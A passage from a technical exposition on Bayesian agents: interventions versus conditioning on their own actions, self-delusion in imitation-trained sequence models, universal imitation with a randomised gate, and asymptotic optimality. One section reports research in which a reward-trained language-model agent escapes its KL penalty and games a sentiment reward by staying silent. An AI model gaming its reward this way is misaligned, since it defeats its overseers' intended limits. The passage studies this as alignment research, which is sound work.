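The repair comes from the theory of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others. Ortega and Braun introduce it with the example of a statistician who models a series of numbers. She observes the first number and updates her beliefs about the model's parameters. Then she simulates a second number from her model. She would not update on that number, since it only reflects what she already believed. Now suppose the source produces a third number that depends on her simulated one. To learn from the third number, she must take the second into account. Her new posterior therefore includes the probability of the third number *given* the second, but leaves out the probability of the second.

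In Pearl's theory, the statistician has *intervened* on the second number. An intervention, written do(a), gives the imposed value probability 1, replacing the probability it would normally have given the variable's causes. Ortega and Braun split this into two steps, in which the statistician samples the number from her model and then imposes it. Intervening requires knowing what causes what. In their causal model, chance selects the environment first, and every action and observation depends on the environment and on everything before it. Setting an action therefore cannot change which environment chance selected.

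If past actions count as interventions, the corrected weights are

v(m | h) = P(m) · ∏ₖ P(oₖ | m, past, aₖ),

again before rescaling. The product over actions has gone, but the actions still appear behind the bar. The agent learns nothing from having pulled lever 1, and it learns from what happened when it did.

### Why the corrected weights solve the problem

Ortega and Braun revise the criterion in the same way, holding the past actions fixed and letting only the observations depend on the environment. Each fixed sequence of actions gives its own criterion, but all of these criteria have the same solution. They state in Theorem 1 that this solution is the Bayesian control rule. Here do(h) denotes a history whose actions the agent has set, and q denotes the agent to be found.

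1. Take the part of the criterion that concerns the action at one step:

   Σₘ P(m) Σₕ P(do(h) | m) Σₐ P(a | m, h) · log₂ [P(a | m, h) / q(a | h)].

2. Split the logarithm of the ratio into a difference. Only the term −log₂ q(a | h) depends on the agent, and the rest is a constant.
3. Use Bayes' rule to replace P(m) · P(do(h) | m) with P(do(h)) · P(m | do(h)), and sum over the specialists first. Their action probabilities merge into one average, P(a | do(h)) = Σₘ P(m | do(h)) · P(a | m, h). What remains to minimise is

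   Σₕ P(do(h)) · [−Σₐ P(a | do(h)) · log₂ q(a | h)].

4. The bracket is the *cross-entropy* of the two distributions, which is smallest exactly when q(a | h) = P(a | do(h)) for every action. This is true for each history separately, so the factors P(do(h)) make no difference. The same argument covers all other steps and the predictions of observations.
5. Work out P(m | do(h)). Bayes' rule gives P(m) times the probability of every action and observation in the history. The actions are interventions, so each has probability 1 under every specialist and drops out. The weights v(m | h) are left.

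The best agent therefore draws a specialist with probability v(m | h) and follows it for one step. In the two-lever example, the weights stay at 0.5 until an observation arrives.

If the observations in that example never become informative, even the best agent is 0.531 bits away from the right specialist at every step, so every agent's total is infinite. In that case, the theorem's proof identifies the best choice at each step, but not an agent with the lowest total. Under the first criterion, the ordinary mixture's total never exceeds 1 bit. Its total is so much lower because that criterion tests it on histories in which the right specialist has chosen all the past actions, and those actions reveal which specialist it is.

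### Why control theory manages without interventions

Ortega and Braun raise an objection to their own argument. Almost every adaptive control method treats actions as ordinary conditions and works well, so "why bother about interventions?" They answer that a maximising agent has already fixed its policy. Choosing the policy with the highest expected utility amounts to giving it probability 1, as an intervention would, so conditioning and intervening lead to the same result.

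*Shaking the foundations* by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) adds that control theorists leave the agent out of the probabilistic model. They treat an action as a label that selects the distribution of the next observation, not as a random event. When they "condition" on an action, they use only the probabilities of observations, which is the same as using the corrected formula. The update for AIXI's mixture works the same way.

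So the objection is right that ordinary control theory avoids this problem. The problem arises when the same model predicts both observations and actions and then generates the actions.

An agent could safely condition on its own actions if each hypothesis correctly described where they came from. Every hypothesis would then give an action the same probability, the one it had in the agent's current mixture, so that probability would cancel in the update. In the lever example, the first pull of lever 1 had probability 0.5 whichever environment was real. The figures 0.9 and 0.1 were the probabilities that the specialists would pull it, but neither specialist was choosing. Ortega and Braun call inference from one's own actions "logically inconsistent", which seems too strong. The inconsistency lies in using a specialist's probabilities for an action that the specialist didn't choose. Agents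 that model themselves correctly and deliberately learn from their actions are part of the question of whether an agent can be one of the programs it considers.

### Sequence models trained on expert records

A *sequence model*, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A designer can train one on records of experts' actions and observations in a single stream, then turn it into an agent by letting it take whatever action it predicts. Ortega and colleagues show that this reproduces the faulty mixture, even if nobody specified a set of specialists.

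A small example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records contain the expert's choice and the result, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them correctly learns that each box is equally likely to be chosen, and that whoever opens a box finds the prize. When the model acts, it picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with probability 1, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The correct probability is 1/2, which the model would get by treating its choice as an intervention.

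The cause is a *confounder*, hidden information that influences both the expert's action and the result. In the records, the action is evidence about where the prize was, because the expert had seen it there. When the model acts without that information, the link no longer exists, but the learned probabilities still contain it. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error self-delusion. If the model could see where the prize was, conditioning on its action and intervening on it would give the same probabilities. The direction of causation also matters, because the agent would be right to infer the prize's location from its choice if opening a box determined that location.

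*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers who hear the weather forecast and slow down when there is ice. A self-driving car trained on records of their driving has no forecast. If it is driving fast, it could infer from its own speed that the road isn't icy.

Hidden information also causes errors that this repair does not fix. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), gusts of wind disturb a compass and also influence which way the expert turns. An imitator that cannot detect the wind learns to turn right when the compass points east, because it misreads an observation rather than its own action.

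Ortega and colleagues also ran the two kinds of agent on a bandit with five arms. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each other arm with probability 0.25. They show three runs of twenty pulls for each agent. The agent that conditioned on its actions settled on the best arm in one run. In another, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and collected five rewards. The agent that treated its actions as interventions tried more arms and ended up pulling mostly the best one in all three runs.

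*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) reports a larger test than the three runs above. They varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong, with 100 trials of 2,000 steps per setting. In the bad settings, the conditioning agent picked an arm at random and repeated it for the rest of the trial, so it was right one time in five. A small change in either error rate could make this agent fail where it had previously succeeded. The intervening agent matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

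The two-lever example explains why the change is so sudden. When the agent is nearly certain of the wrong specialist, its own pulls supply an average of 2.54 bits of false evidence per step, and the payouts supply 0.79 bits of true evidence against that specialist, so the agent tends to keep its wrong belief. If the payouts are right 95 per cent of the time instead of 75, the true evidence rises to 3.82 bits and the agent recovers. Both quantities come from the formula (1 − 2ε) · log₂((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the specialist's error rate for the false evidence and the feedback's error rate for the true evidence. They are therefore equal exactly when the specialist and the feedback are equally reliable. In the five-armed bandit, the figures are 1.29 bits of false evidence and 0.55 bits of true evidence.

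An expert who rarely errs is therefore dangerous to imitate in this way, because each of its actions reveals so much. Vuorio and colleagues conclude more generally that the error is large when the expert is deterministic and the environment noisy, or when the hidden variable always affects the expert but only sometimes affects what happens. The error is small when observations quickly reveal the hidden variable.

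### Remedies

For training, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes an action sampled from that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden variable, reveals what it would have done. The model's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action, whichever action it took itself. The expert's answer is then left out of the history, and the interaction continues from the model's action. Since the model itself sampled the actions in these histories, they carry no information about the hidden variable, and training removes any tendency to treat them as evidence. For observations, the ordinary penalty for bad prediction is enough. If the model can represent the solution, training leads it to the Bayesian control rule's probabilities.

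This method needs an expert who can answer questions during training. Swamy and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to FORWARD, an older imitation algorithm with the same requirement. With fixed records alone, the method fails as soon as the model's action differs from the recorded one, because no one knows what the expert would have seen next. Switching to another record that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because that record may have been produced under a different hidden variable. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Ortega and colleagues left learning from fixed records as an open problem.

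Vuorio and colleagues solved part of the problem. Their imitator explores the real environment and learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. It uses this inference to label each of the expert's records with a probable value, learns what the expert does for each value, and infers the value in the same way when it acts. It needs access to the environment but not to the expert. They also prove that records alone can suffice if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, the hidden variable stays constant within each, and every action recurs endlessly in every state. The environment's behaviour can then be worked out separately for each record. Swamy and colleagues maintain that interaction is necessary. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because endless records of that kind contain the results that an agent would otherwise have to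 obtain by acting.

A simpler remedy is to train the model further on what happens when it acts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A small model learned from records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were always the same, but the last five varied and only the experts knew those. The lock always opened for the experts, so the model came to expect it to open once the last switches were set, even when the model had set them itself. After training on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, the model largely stopped expecting its guesses to be right, and the relative entropy between its expectations and the truth fell from 1.386 to 0.177. It still didn't know the code, so its success rate barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

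Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about the future. In their game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model trained on random players and conditioned on winning gives hearts a probability of 2/3 in the first round, because most random players who start with a diamond choose a heart later and lose. The model itself would always follow a first diamond with two more, but it uses the first move as evidence about what kind of player is moving. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games leads to an optimal policy.

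### Tests on language models

In a language model, the words it generates are its actions, and the user's words are its observations. Ordinary generation conditions on both in the same way. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

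Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran an experiment close to this case. The model Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and answered again. For the second answer, the experimenters either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Showing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21.

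The cleanest comparison is the one with blank advice, which gave the model no new information. With its answer visible, the model was overconfident by 0.210 and never changed that answer, whereas with the answer hidden its confidence was almost exactly right. The model wasn't merely copying the visible answer. In a separate task of picking the even number, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its answer with the wrong one, and it switched 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when they showed its real answer.

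One would expect this if the model treated its own guess as evidence, but the experiment can't distinguish that from a learned preference for consistency, which is how Kumaran and colleagues describe the result. The model also departed from Bayes' rule when its answer was hidden, reacting to contrary advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested longer histories and found that models make more errors when their earlier errors are in view. Asking them to check their work didn't fix this, but showing them only the most recent turns helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models have the same problem, but it disappears when a model reasons at length before answering. The effect resembles the card game more than the padlock, because in human text a page full of mistakes is evidence of a careless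 writer, who will probably make more.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that errors and invented facts spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones. Replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of the answers while using about an eighth of the text. Cutting replies is cruder than intervening on them, because an intervention only stops the model from treating a reply as evidence and keeps the reply as context for what follows. Without that context, for example, the model couldn't tell what a user meant by "no, the other one".

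Assistants have usually had further training on their own outputs, which should reduce the problem if Douglas and colleagues' argument is right. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that after such training, models implicitly recognise text they have generated and respond to it with much less random outputs. A model must distinguish its actions from its observations to treat them differently, but less random outputs don't show that it draws the right conclusions from each.

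One training method avoids the confounder by construction. A *decision-pretrained transformer* receives histories from many bandits and learns to predict the best arm in each. If a random policy produced the histories, their actions carry no information about which arm is best, so conditioning on the actions gives the same result as treating them as interventions. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the transformer samples from the posterior. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this using two properties that every posterior sampler must have. The model's action probabilities must not depend on the order in which the same pulls and rewards occurred, and they must stay the same on average when the model continues a history with its own predictions.

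The trained models consistently failed the first test. Two variants that also predict rewards, as the second test requires, failed it too. They failed even where their choices earned almost as much as those of a true Thompson sampler. Chen and colleagues didn't test specifically for self-delusion. The lever agent that counts its own pulls would pass both tests, because its weights ignore order and stay constant on average.

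## What if the programs supply the actions as well as the observations?

In AIXI and in the sampler of Leike and colleagues, the programs describe only an environment, and the agent has to work out the policy. Each program could instead generate the whole history, including the actions. The agent would then need no planner, because it would take the next action generated by the program it sampled.

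With environment programs, the designer has to supply a reward, a discount scheme and a way to compute optimal policies, though Ortega and Braun admit that computing them is often intractable. The designer needs none of these if the programs generate whole histories, but something else then has to make good action tendencies more probable than bad ones. Ortega's technical report of March 2026 takes this second approach and replaces the hand-built pairs of predictions and policies that he and Braun used in 2010 with every computable generator of histories.

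### One stream and a gate

Ortega combines actions and observations into a single stream of symbols from a finite alphabet. A program assigns a probability to each possible next symbol after any string. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the program stops. The class contains every such program whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. A program of length l has weight 2⁻ˡ, as in Solomonoff's prior.

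The programs don't mark which symbols are actions and which are observations. In Ortega's version, an outside rule called the *gate* determines at each position whether the next symbol comes from the agent or the world, and this rule may depend on all the symbols so far. Each unbroken run of symbols from the agent is one action, and each run from the world is one observation, so an action can be anything from a single command to a whole experimental procedure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a similar mixture over whole "universes" and extracts a policy part and an environment part.

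If the programs supply the actions as well as the observations, the agent follows the Bayesian control rule. It samples a program from the posterior, takes the next action from that program, and updates the posterior only on the observations.

### A tie that experience cannot break

Suppose two programs, p and q, give the same probability to every observation after every history and action, but p always presses the left lever and q always presses the right one. Program p is 10 bits long and q is 12. Since the update uses only the probabilities of observations, every factor is the same for both and cancels:

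w(p | h) / w(q | h) = 2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻¹² = 4.

If these are the only programs, their weights start at 0.8 and 0.2 and never change. Suppose the right lever gives a reward of 1 and the left lever gives 0, and both programs predict this. The agent then predicts every reward correctly from the first step, but it presses the left lever 80 per cent of the time for ever and averages a reward of 0.2 per step. The zero rewards don't lower p's weight, because p predicted them.

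Ortega uses such a pair to explain why an agent must not update on its own actions. But without that update, the weights don't move towards the better program either.

The same thing happens with many programs. Group them by their *observation law*, the probabilities they give to observations. Let W(e | h) be the total posterior weight of the programs with law e, and let Tₑ(a | h) be the average of their action tendencies, weighted by their prior weights. Then

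P(a | h) = Σₑ W(e | h) · Tₑ(a | h).

Experience changes W but never the weights inside Tₑ. It therefore affects the probabilities of action tendencies only through their prior association with observation laws. If each program's prior weight were the product of one weight for its law and another for its tendency, there would be no such association, and no observation could make one tendency more probable than another. The agent's behaviour could still change with the history, but only in ways the prior had already fixed.

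A real programming language does create some association, because the two parts of a program can share code. A program that describes a world and maximises reward in it needs only a planner added to the description. But a program that minimises reward needs almost the same planner, with one sign reversed, so a preference for short programs gives the agent hardly any reason to favour the maximiser.

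### What could break it?

Rewards alone can't distinguish p from q. In Ortega's framework a reward is just another observation, and it raises a program's weight only if the program predicted it better than the others did. Better experiments don't help either. Ortega recommends choosing actions for which the plausible programs predict different outcomes, which helps to separate observation laws, but p and q make the same predictions for every action.

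The designer could use a goal to choose the actions, pairing each observation law with the policy that best serves the goal if that law is true. Ortega and Braun built their agents this way, and their convergence theorem requires that hypotheses the agent can't tell apart share a policy. But using a goal brings back the reward and the planner that the new design was meant to avoid.

Demonstrations do count as evidence, because an action taken by somebody else reaches the agent as part of an observation. Suppose the example is changed slightly, so that p gives the right lever a probability of 0.1, q gives it 0.9, and the next lever press sometimes comes from the world instead of the agent. One demonstration of the right lever changes the odds of p to q from 4 : 1 to 4 : 9. A second changes them to 4 : 81, which gives q a weight of 0.953.

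The demonstrations must come from someone other than the learner. Ortega and colleagues consider a language model whose own text ends up in its later training data. The model then treats its earlier guesses as someone else's knowledge, and training on them reinforces its errors.

A further difficulty is what Ortega calls the *identifiability problem*. A third program might predict that other people press the right lever, but press the left one when its own turn comes, and demonstrations would never count against it. In Ortega's example, the learner is given a list of prompts with labels and has to supply the last label. If a signal before each label shows whether the learner is to watch or to act, all of its evidence is about labels that follow the signal to watch, and it may have no evidence about what to do when the signal changes.

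His solution is to hide the signal. Whenever an action is due, the gate tosses a coin to decide who writes it, and the agent must set its probabilities without knowing the result. If the world writes, the agent sees a *third-party action*. If the agent writes, the action that the world would have written is the *counterfactual action*, and Ortega judges the agent by how closely it matches that action. In a summary for general readers, he compares this to cooking with a chef who unpredictably either shows the next step or waits for the learner to take it. The two-faced program is then impossible, because a program's probabilities depend only on the symbols so far, and those are the same whoever writes next.

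### The guarantee and its conditions

The theorem assumes that the agent uses the universal mixture and that the world follows a single program in the class, one that never stops. Whenever an action is due, the coin gives the turn to the agent with probability ρ, strictly between 0 and 1. ρ may depend on the history, but given the history, the coin must be independent of what the world would write. Whoever gets the turn keeps it until the action is complete, and the agent gets infinitely many turns.

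The proof has three steps.

1. Just before each coin toss, measure the relative entropy between the world's distribution for the next action and the agent's. The toss can't affect this number. The expected total over the agent's turns therefore equals the expected total over the world's turns, with each term multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ). Ortega calls this the transfer lemma.
2. The world's turns are part of what the agent observes, so the limit on a universal mixture's extra surprise covers them. If the true program is l bits long, the expected total over the world's turns is at most l · ln 2 in natural units.
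3. If ρ/(1 − ρ) never exceeds some number r, the expected total over the agent's turns is at most r · l · ln 2.

If the world's actions are deterministic, the expected number of times the agent writes a different action is also at most r · l · ln 2. If they are random, the expected number of turns on which the two distributions differ by more than ε is at most r · l · ln 2 / (2ε²). The difference here is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. The table shows both bounds for a world program of 100 bits.

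| Agent's share of turns | r | Expected wrong actions, at most | Expected differences above 0.1, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 69 | 3,466 |
| 90% | 9 | 624 | 31,192 |
| 99% | 99 | 6,862 | 343,108 |

These numbers are small for a guarantee that covers an infinite future, but the demonstrator can never stop acting. For r to stay finite, the world must keep a fixed share of the turns forever, and the bound grows without limit as that share shrinks.

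The theorem also requires the world to be a single program that responds to the symbols written so far, so its response to an action can't depend on who wrote it. The boxes with the prize and the frog don't fit, because the expert always finds the prize and the agent finds it only half the time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover demonstrators who act on information that the agent lacks, unless the stream shows who acted, which might help the agent tell the demonstrator's turns from its own.

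Ortega names two ways the gate can fail. The first is selection bias. If the gate passes the turn to the agent exactly when the world was about to press the right lever, the agent sees only presses of the left lever and learns the wrong rule from accurate data. A milder form occurs when demonstrations cover easy cases and the agent has to act in hard ones. The second is a cue in the history that reveals whose turn comes next, because the agent can then learn separate rules for watching and acting, which brings back the tie.

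Ortega answers the problem of untested tendencies, but he relies on an assumption about the interface. He says that without a randomised gate, the action tendencies are generally not identifiable. He also says that the result is not a safety guarantee, because it limits how far the agent departs from what the world would have written but not what happens afterwards. He assumes a device that can sample from any program in the class, although the universal mixture is uncomputable.

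### Is reward optional?

Ortega argues that reward maximisation is a modelling choice inherited from the psychology of conditioning and from optimal control, not part of what it means to act with a purpose. People learn much of their behaviour from others. A child learns to apologise and take turns, and a driver in a new country learns to merge by watching others, and neither receives a score. Ortega calls what they acquire *schemas*, reusable rules that produce the next step from the situation. In his theory, a schema is a computable part of a program, and it gains weight if it helps a short program predict the world's responses.

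Two corollaries describe how much the agent can learn in this way. For any computable rule from prompts to actions, including random rules, there is a world and a gate that teach the agent the rule with finite total divergence. The world repeats each prompt infinitely often. The second corollary divides the prompts into finitely many infinite groups, each with its own rule. New prompts keep appearing arbitrarily late, but the agent makes only finitely many large errors, so after some point it also handles prompts it has never seen, which it couldn't do by memorising examples. The correct action might be a program that passes a test in one group, a choice consistent with past comparisons in another, and the controller that earns the most reward in a decision problem described in the prompt in a third.

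Reward maximisation is therefore one schema among many, so a universal agent need not have a reward built in. But somebody has to provide the demonstrations. To teach the last of these schemas, the world must produce optimal controllers on its turns, so the teacher has to do the planning that Ortega removed from the agent. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the agent to do better than its demonstrator. If the chef oversalts the soup, an agent that oversalts it in the same way has made no mistake by the theorem's standard. The demonstrator, rather than a reward, now determines the agent's purpose, and where there are no demonstrations, the choice of programming language determines it.

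### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Tossing a coin to decide when to ask for a demonstration is wasteful, because the agent asks as often when it is certain as when it has no idea what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) bases the decision on the agent's uncertainty instead. The agent's hypotheses are policies that the demonstrator might be following, and it needs no model of the environment. It updates only on actions that the demonstrator chose. It acts in three stages.

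1. Rank the policies by posterior weight. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining policies gives it.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to act.

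Suppose two policies remain. One gives left 0.9 and right 0.1, and the other gives left 0.6 and right 0.4. The imitator uses the smaller of the two probabilities for each action, so it goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. In the original tie, one policy always presses left and the other always presses right, so both minimums are 0. A posterior sampler would keep pressing left 80 per cent of the time, but this imitator asks (if α is at most 0.2), and a single answer shows which policy is correct.

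Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's true policy is in the class, with prior weight w. They prove that it stays among the remaining policies for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that if θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| the number of actions, then

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all steps. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, so this demonstrator, unlike Ortega's, has less and less to do. The cube allows an infinite number of questions, however. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

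With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, while Ortega's grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and suggest that starting with a run of demonstrations would often raise the true policy's weight quickly.

Their simulation needed far fewer questions than the theorem allows. An imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, and there were about half a million possible policies. The imitator asked 487 questions on average in 32,768 steps, or about 4 per cent of the times when a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. If all the policies started with equal weight, the theorem's bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions. The bound is this large mainly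 because the proof is loose, although the features in this example are also easy to learn because they are independent of each other.

Cohen and colleagues' bound has the larger constant, but it limits the relative entropy in the opposite direction to Ortega's. Ortega's direction penalises the agent for giving too little probability to what the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator never presses a red button and the agent presses it 1 per cent of the time, the relative entropy is only about 0.01 per turn in Ortega's direction, but infinite in the other. Cohen and colleagues' bound covers all the histories the imitator may produce, provided that the true policy stays among those the imitator keeps and the environment responds in the same way whoever is acting. They conclude that events the demonstrator would almost never cause remain improbable under the imitator, even if the environment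 doesn't restart after an accident.

This last theorem is very weak for events that are rare but possible. With the numbers above, even over a single step, the bound drops below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−3,600,000). The theorem is therefore useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do. The designer must also choose α without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on how to estimate w.

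### Simple behaviour in new situations

The difference between the two directions matters most when a system uses the imitator's probabilities for something other than sampling. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a common way of training language models, in which a developer trains the model to earn reward but penalises it for moving too far, in relative entropy, from a base model that imitates people. The paper shows that if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, the penalty may do little to prevent behaviour that the people would never show.

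The argument uses a tie like the one between p and q. Given an event that has never happened and a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, every program has a twin that behaves identically until the event occurs and follows that policy from then on. The twin needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and the search for the policy. If this takes 20 bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Both make the same predictions until the event, so this ratio stays the same however many demonstrations the imitator has seen. When the event occurs, the reward-seeking policy still has about a millionth of the imitator's total weight, and a trained agent can switch to that policy for a one-off penalty of roughly 20 bits.

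More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to come. This happens extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An agent that only samples from the imitator, as Ortega's does, would adopt the reward-seeking policy about once in a million such occasions, so the risk at each new event is small. This is consistent with his theorem, which limits the total divergence but not when it occurs or how much harm a single deviation does. An optimiser is more dangerous because it searches for this rare behaviour and then follows it consistently.

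To test whether real models behave at all like this, they trained an agent on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total budget was 10 or 20 natural units of relative entropy per conversation. With 20, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the relative entropy came from the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. Even the smaller budget corresponds to behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that one human teacher in 22,000 would sit in silence while a student apologises for bothering them. A second language model compared transcripts and rated the base model better than the 20-unit agent 89 per cent of the time.

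The experiment supports the claim that imitators allow simple behaviour that people don't show. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't test the claim that behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than the reward it earns. The imitator in the experiment, Mixtral, is also not Bayesian.

Their remedy is to replace the base model with the imitator that asks for help. If a twin has enough weight to stay on the imitator's list, it disagrees with the original when the event occurs, and the imitator asks. Otherwise the twin has no influence. As long as the true policy is on the list, no action gets a higher probability than the demonstrator would give it, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero, however large the budget. Nobody yet has a practical approximation to this imitator. They are reluctant to recommend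 using several trained models in place of the list where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all share a blind spot and then none of them would ask.

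## Does an agent that samples from its posterior come to act well?

The guarantees for imitators compare an agent with its demonstrator. An agent with a reward can instead follow the policy that would be optimal if the program it has drawn were true. The natural comparison is then with the best policy for the true environment. The agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap at each step between the best value any policy could still achieve and the value of its own policy tends to zero over time.

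The gap counts only what the agent can still achieve from its current history. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent caught in a trap is therefore acting optimally, because no other policy would do better from there.

### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

The gap differs from run to run because the environment and the agent's draws are both random, so it can tend to zero in more than one sense. In the table, "almost every run" means with probability 1.

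| Kind | What tends to zero | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, on almost every run | Finitely many gaps above any given size |
| In mean | The expected gap at step t | Large gaps for ever, if they become ever less likely |
| Weak | The average gap over the first n steps, on almost every run | Large gaps for ever, if their share of the steps tends to zero |

Strong optimality implies the other two. Since the gap always lies between 0 and 1, optimality in mean holds exactly when the probability of a gap above any given size tends to zero.

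Weak optimality doesn't imply optimality in mean. Leike and colleagues give the example of a bandit with one arm that always pays 0 and another that always pays 1, and a policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The policy makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so its average gap tends to zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is certain to be at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so the expected gap doesn't tend to zero.

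Optimality in mean doesn't imply weak optimality either. Divide time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. Suppose that the gap is 1 throughout block n with probability 1/n, independently of the other blocks, and otherwise 0. The expected gap in block n is then 1/n, which tends to zero, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so blocks with gap 1 keep occurring. Each one takes up at least half of the time elapsed by its end, so the average gap keeps returning to at least 1/2.

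### Why a strongly optimal agent has to randomise

In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount weights are computable. The proof uses two actions, *up*, which always gives 1/2, and *down*, which always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that is about to go down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.365, while going up forever is worth 0.5. A strongly optimal policy can therefore go down three times in a row only finitely often.

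A second environment is the same as the first until after the last time the policy goes down three times in a row. From then on, the third consecutive *down*, and every *down* that directly follows it, gives a reward of 1. The policy sees the same history in both environments, so it never finds this reward and receives at most 1/2 per step. Going down from now on would be worth 0.81, so the gap never falls below 0.31. For other discount functions, the same construction gives a gap of at least 1/4. Kim and Lee point out that this also rules out the weaker aim of eventually keeping the gap below some ε smaller than 1/4.

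The proof requires a last time that is the same on every run, and a policy that randomises need not have one. Suppose the policy goes down at step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently at each step. This probability tends to zero, so the policy's value tends to 1/2, the best possible in the first environment. The chance of three *downs* in a row is about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so the policy keeps testing for the hidden reward forever. Because each choice is independent, the policy will probably go up next even after two *downs*, so its value stays close to 1/2 during a test.

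Weak optimality is easier to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter built a policy that goes down a list of programs to the first one that fits the history, and acts as if that program were true. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts have to grow because some programs differ only in the results of long sequences of actions. They take up about 100 of the first million steps. The policy is weakly optimal in deterministic environments under geometric discounting.

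No deterministic policy achieves even this if the agent is very far-sighted. Lattimore and Hutter give step t the weight 1/(t(t + 1)), so the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. *Down* now gives 1/4 instead of 0, and the hidden reward becomes available only after the agent has gone down at every step from some t to 2t. A policy that keeps testing for the reward in this way spends too much of its life doing so, but it can miss the reward if it stops.

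### Convergence for finitely many programs

In 2010, Ortega and Braun proved a convergence theorem for the Bayesian control rule. It covers finitely many programs, one of which is true, and concerns actions rather than value. Under two conditions, the agent's action probabilities converge on almost every run to those of the true program's policy.

The proof follows the evidence against each false program. Each observation adds

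ln [ (probability under the true program) / (probability under the false program) ]

to a running total. If the total tends to infinity, the false program's weight tends to zero. The difficulty is that the total grows at different rates under different policies, and the agent may draw a new policy at every step. Ortega and Braun therefore split the total into parts, one for each program whose policy the agent was following at the time.

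Their first condition, *boundedness*, requires evidence to accumulate steadily. For any small probability δ there must be a fixed number C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each part stays within C of its average.

The average evidence against a false program can grow without limit while the agent still often follows that program's policy. Suppose that a bell rings at step t with probability 1/t², starting at step 2, while a false program gives this a probability of e^(−t²). One ring would practically refute the false program, and the average evidence against it grows by about one natural unit per step. But with probability 1/2 the bell never rings, and the odds in favour of the false program then nearly double. If the two programs started with equal weight, the agent in those runs keeps following the false program's policy about two thirds of the time. The average grows only because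 a few runs contain an enormous amount of evidence.

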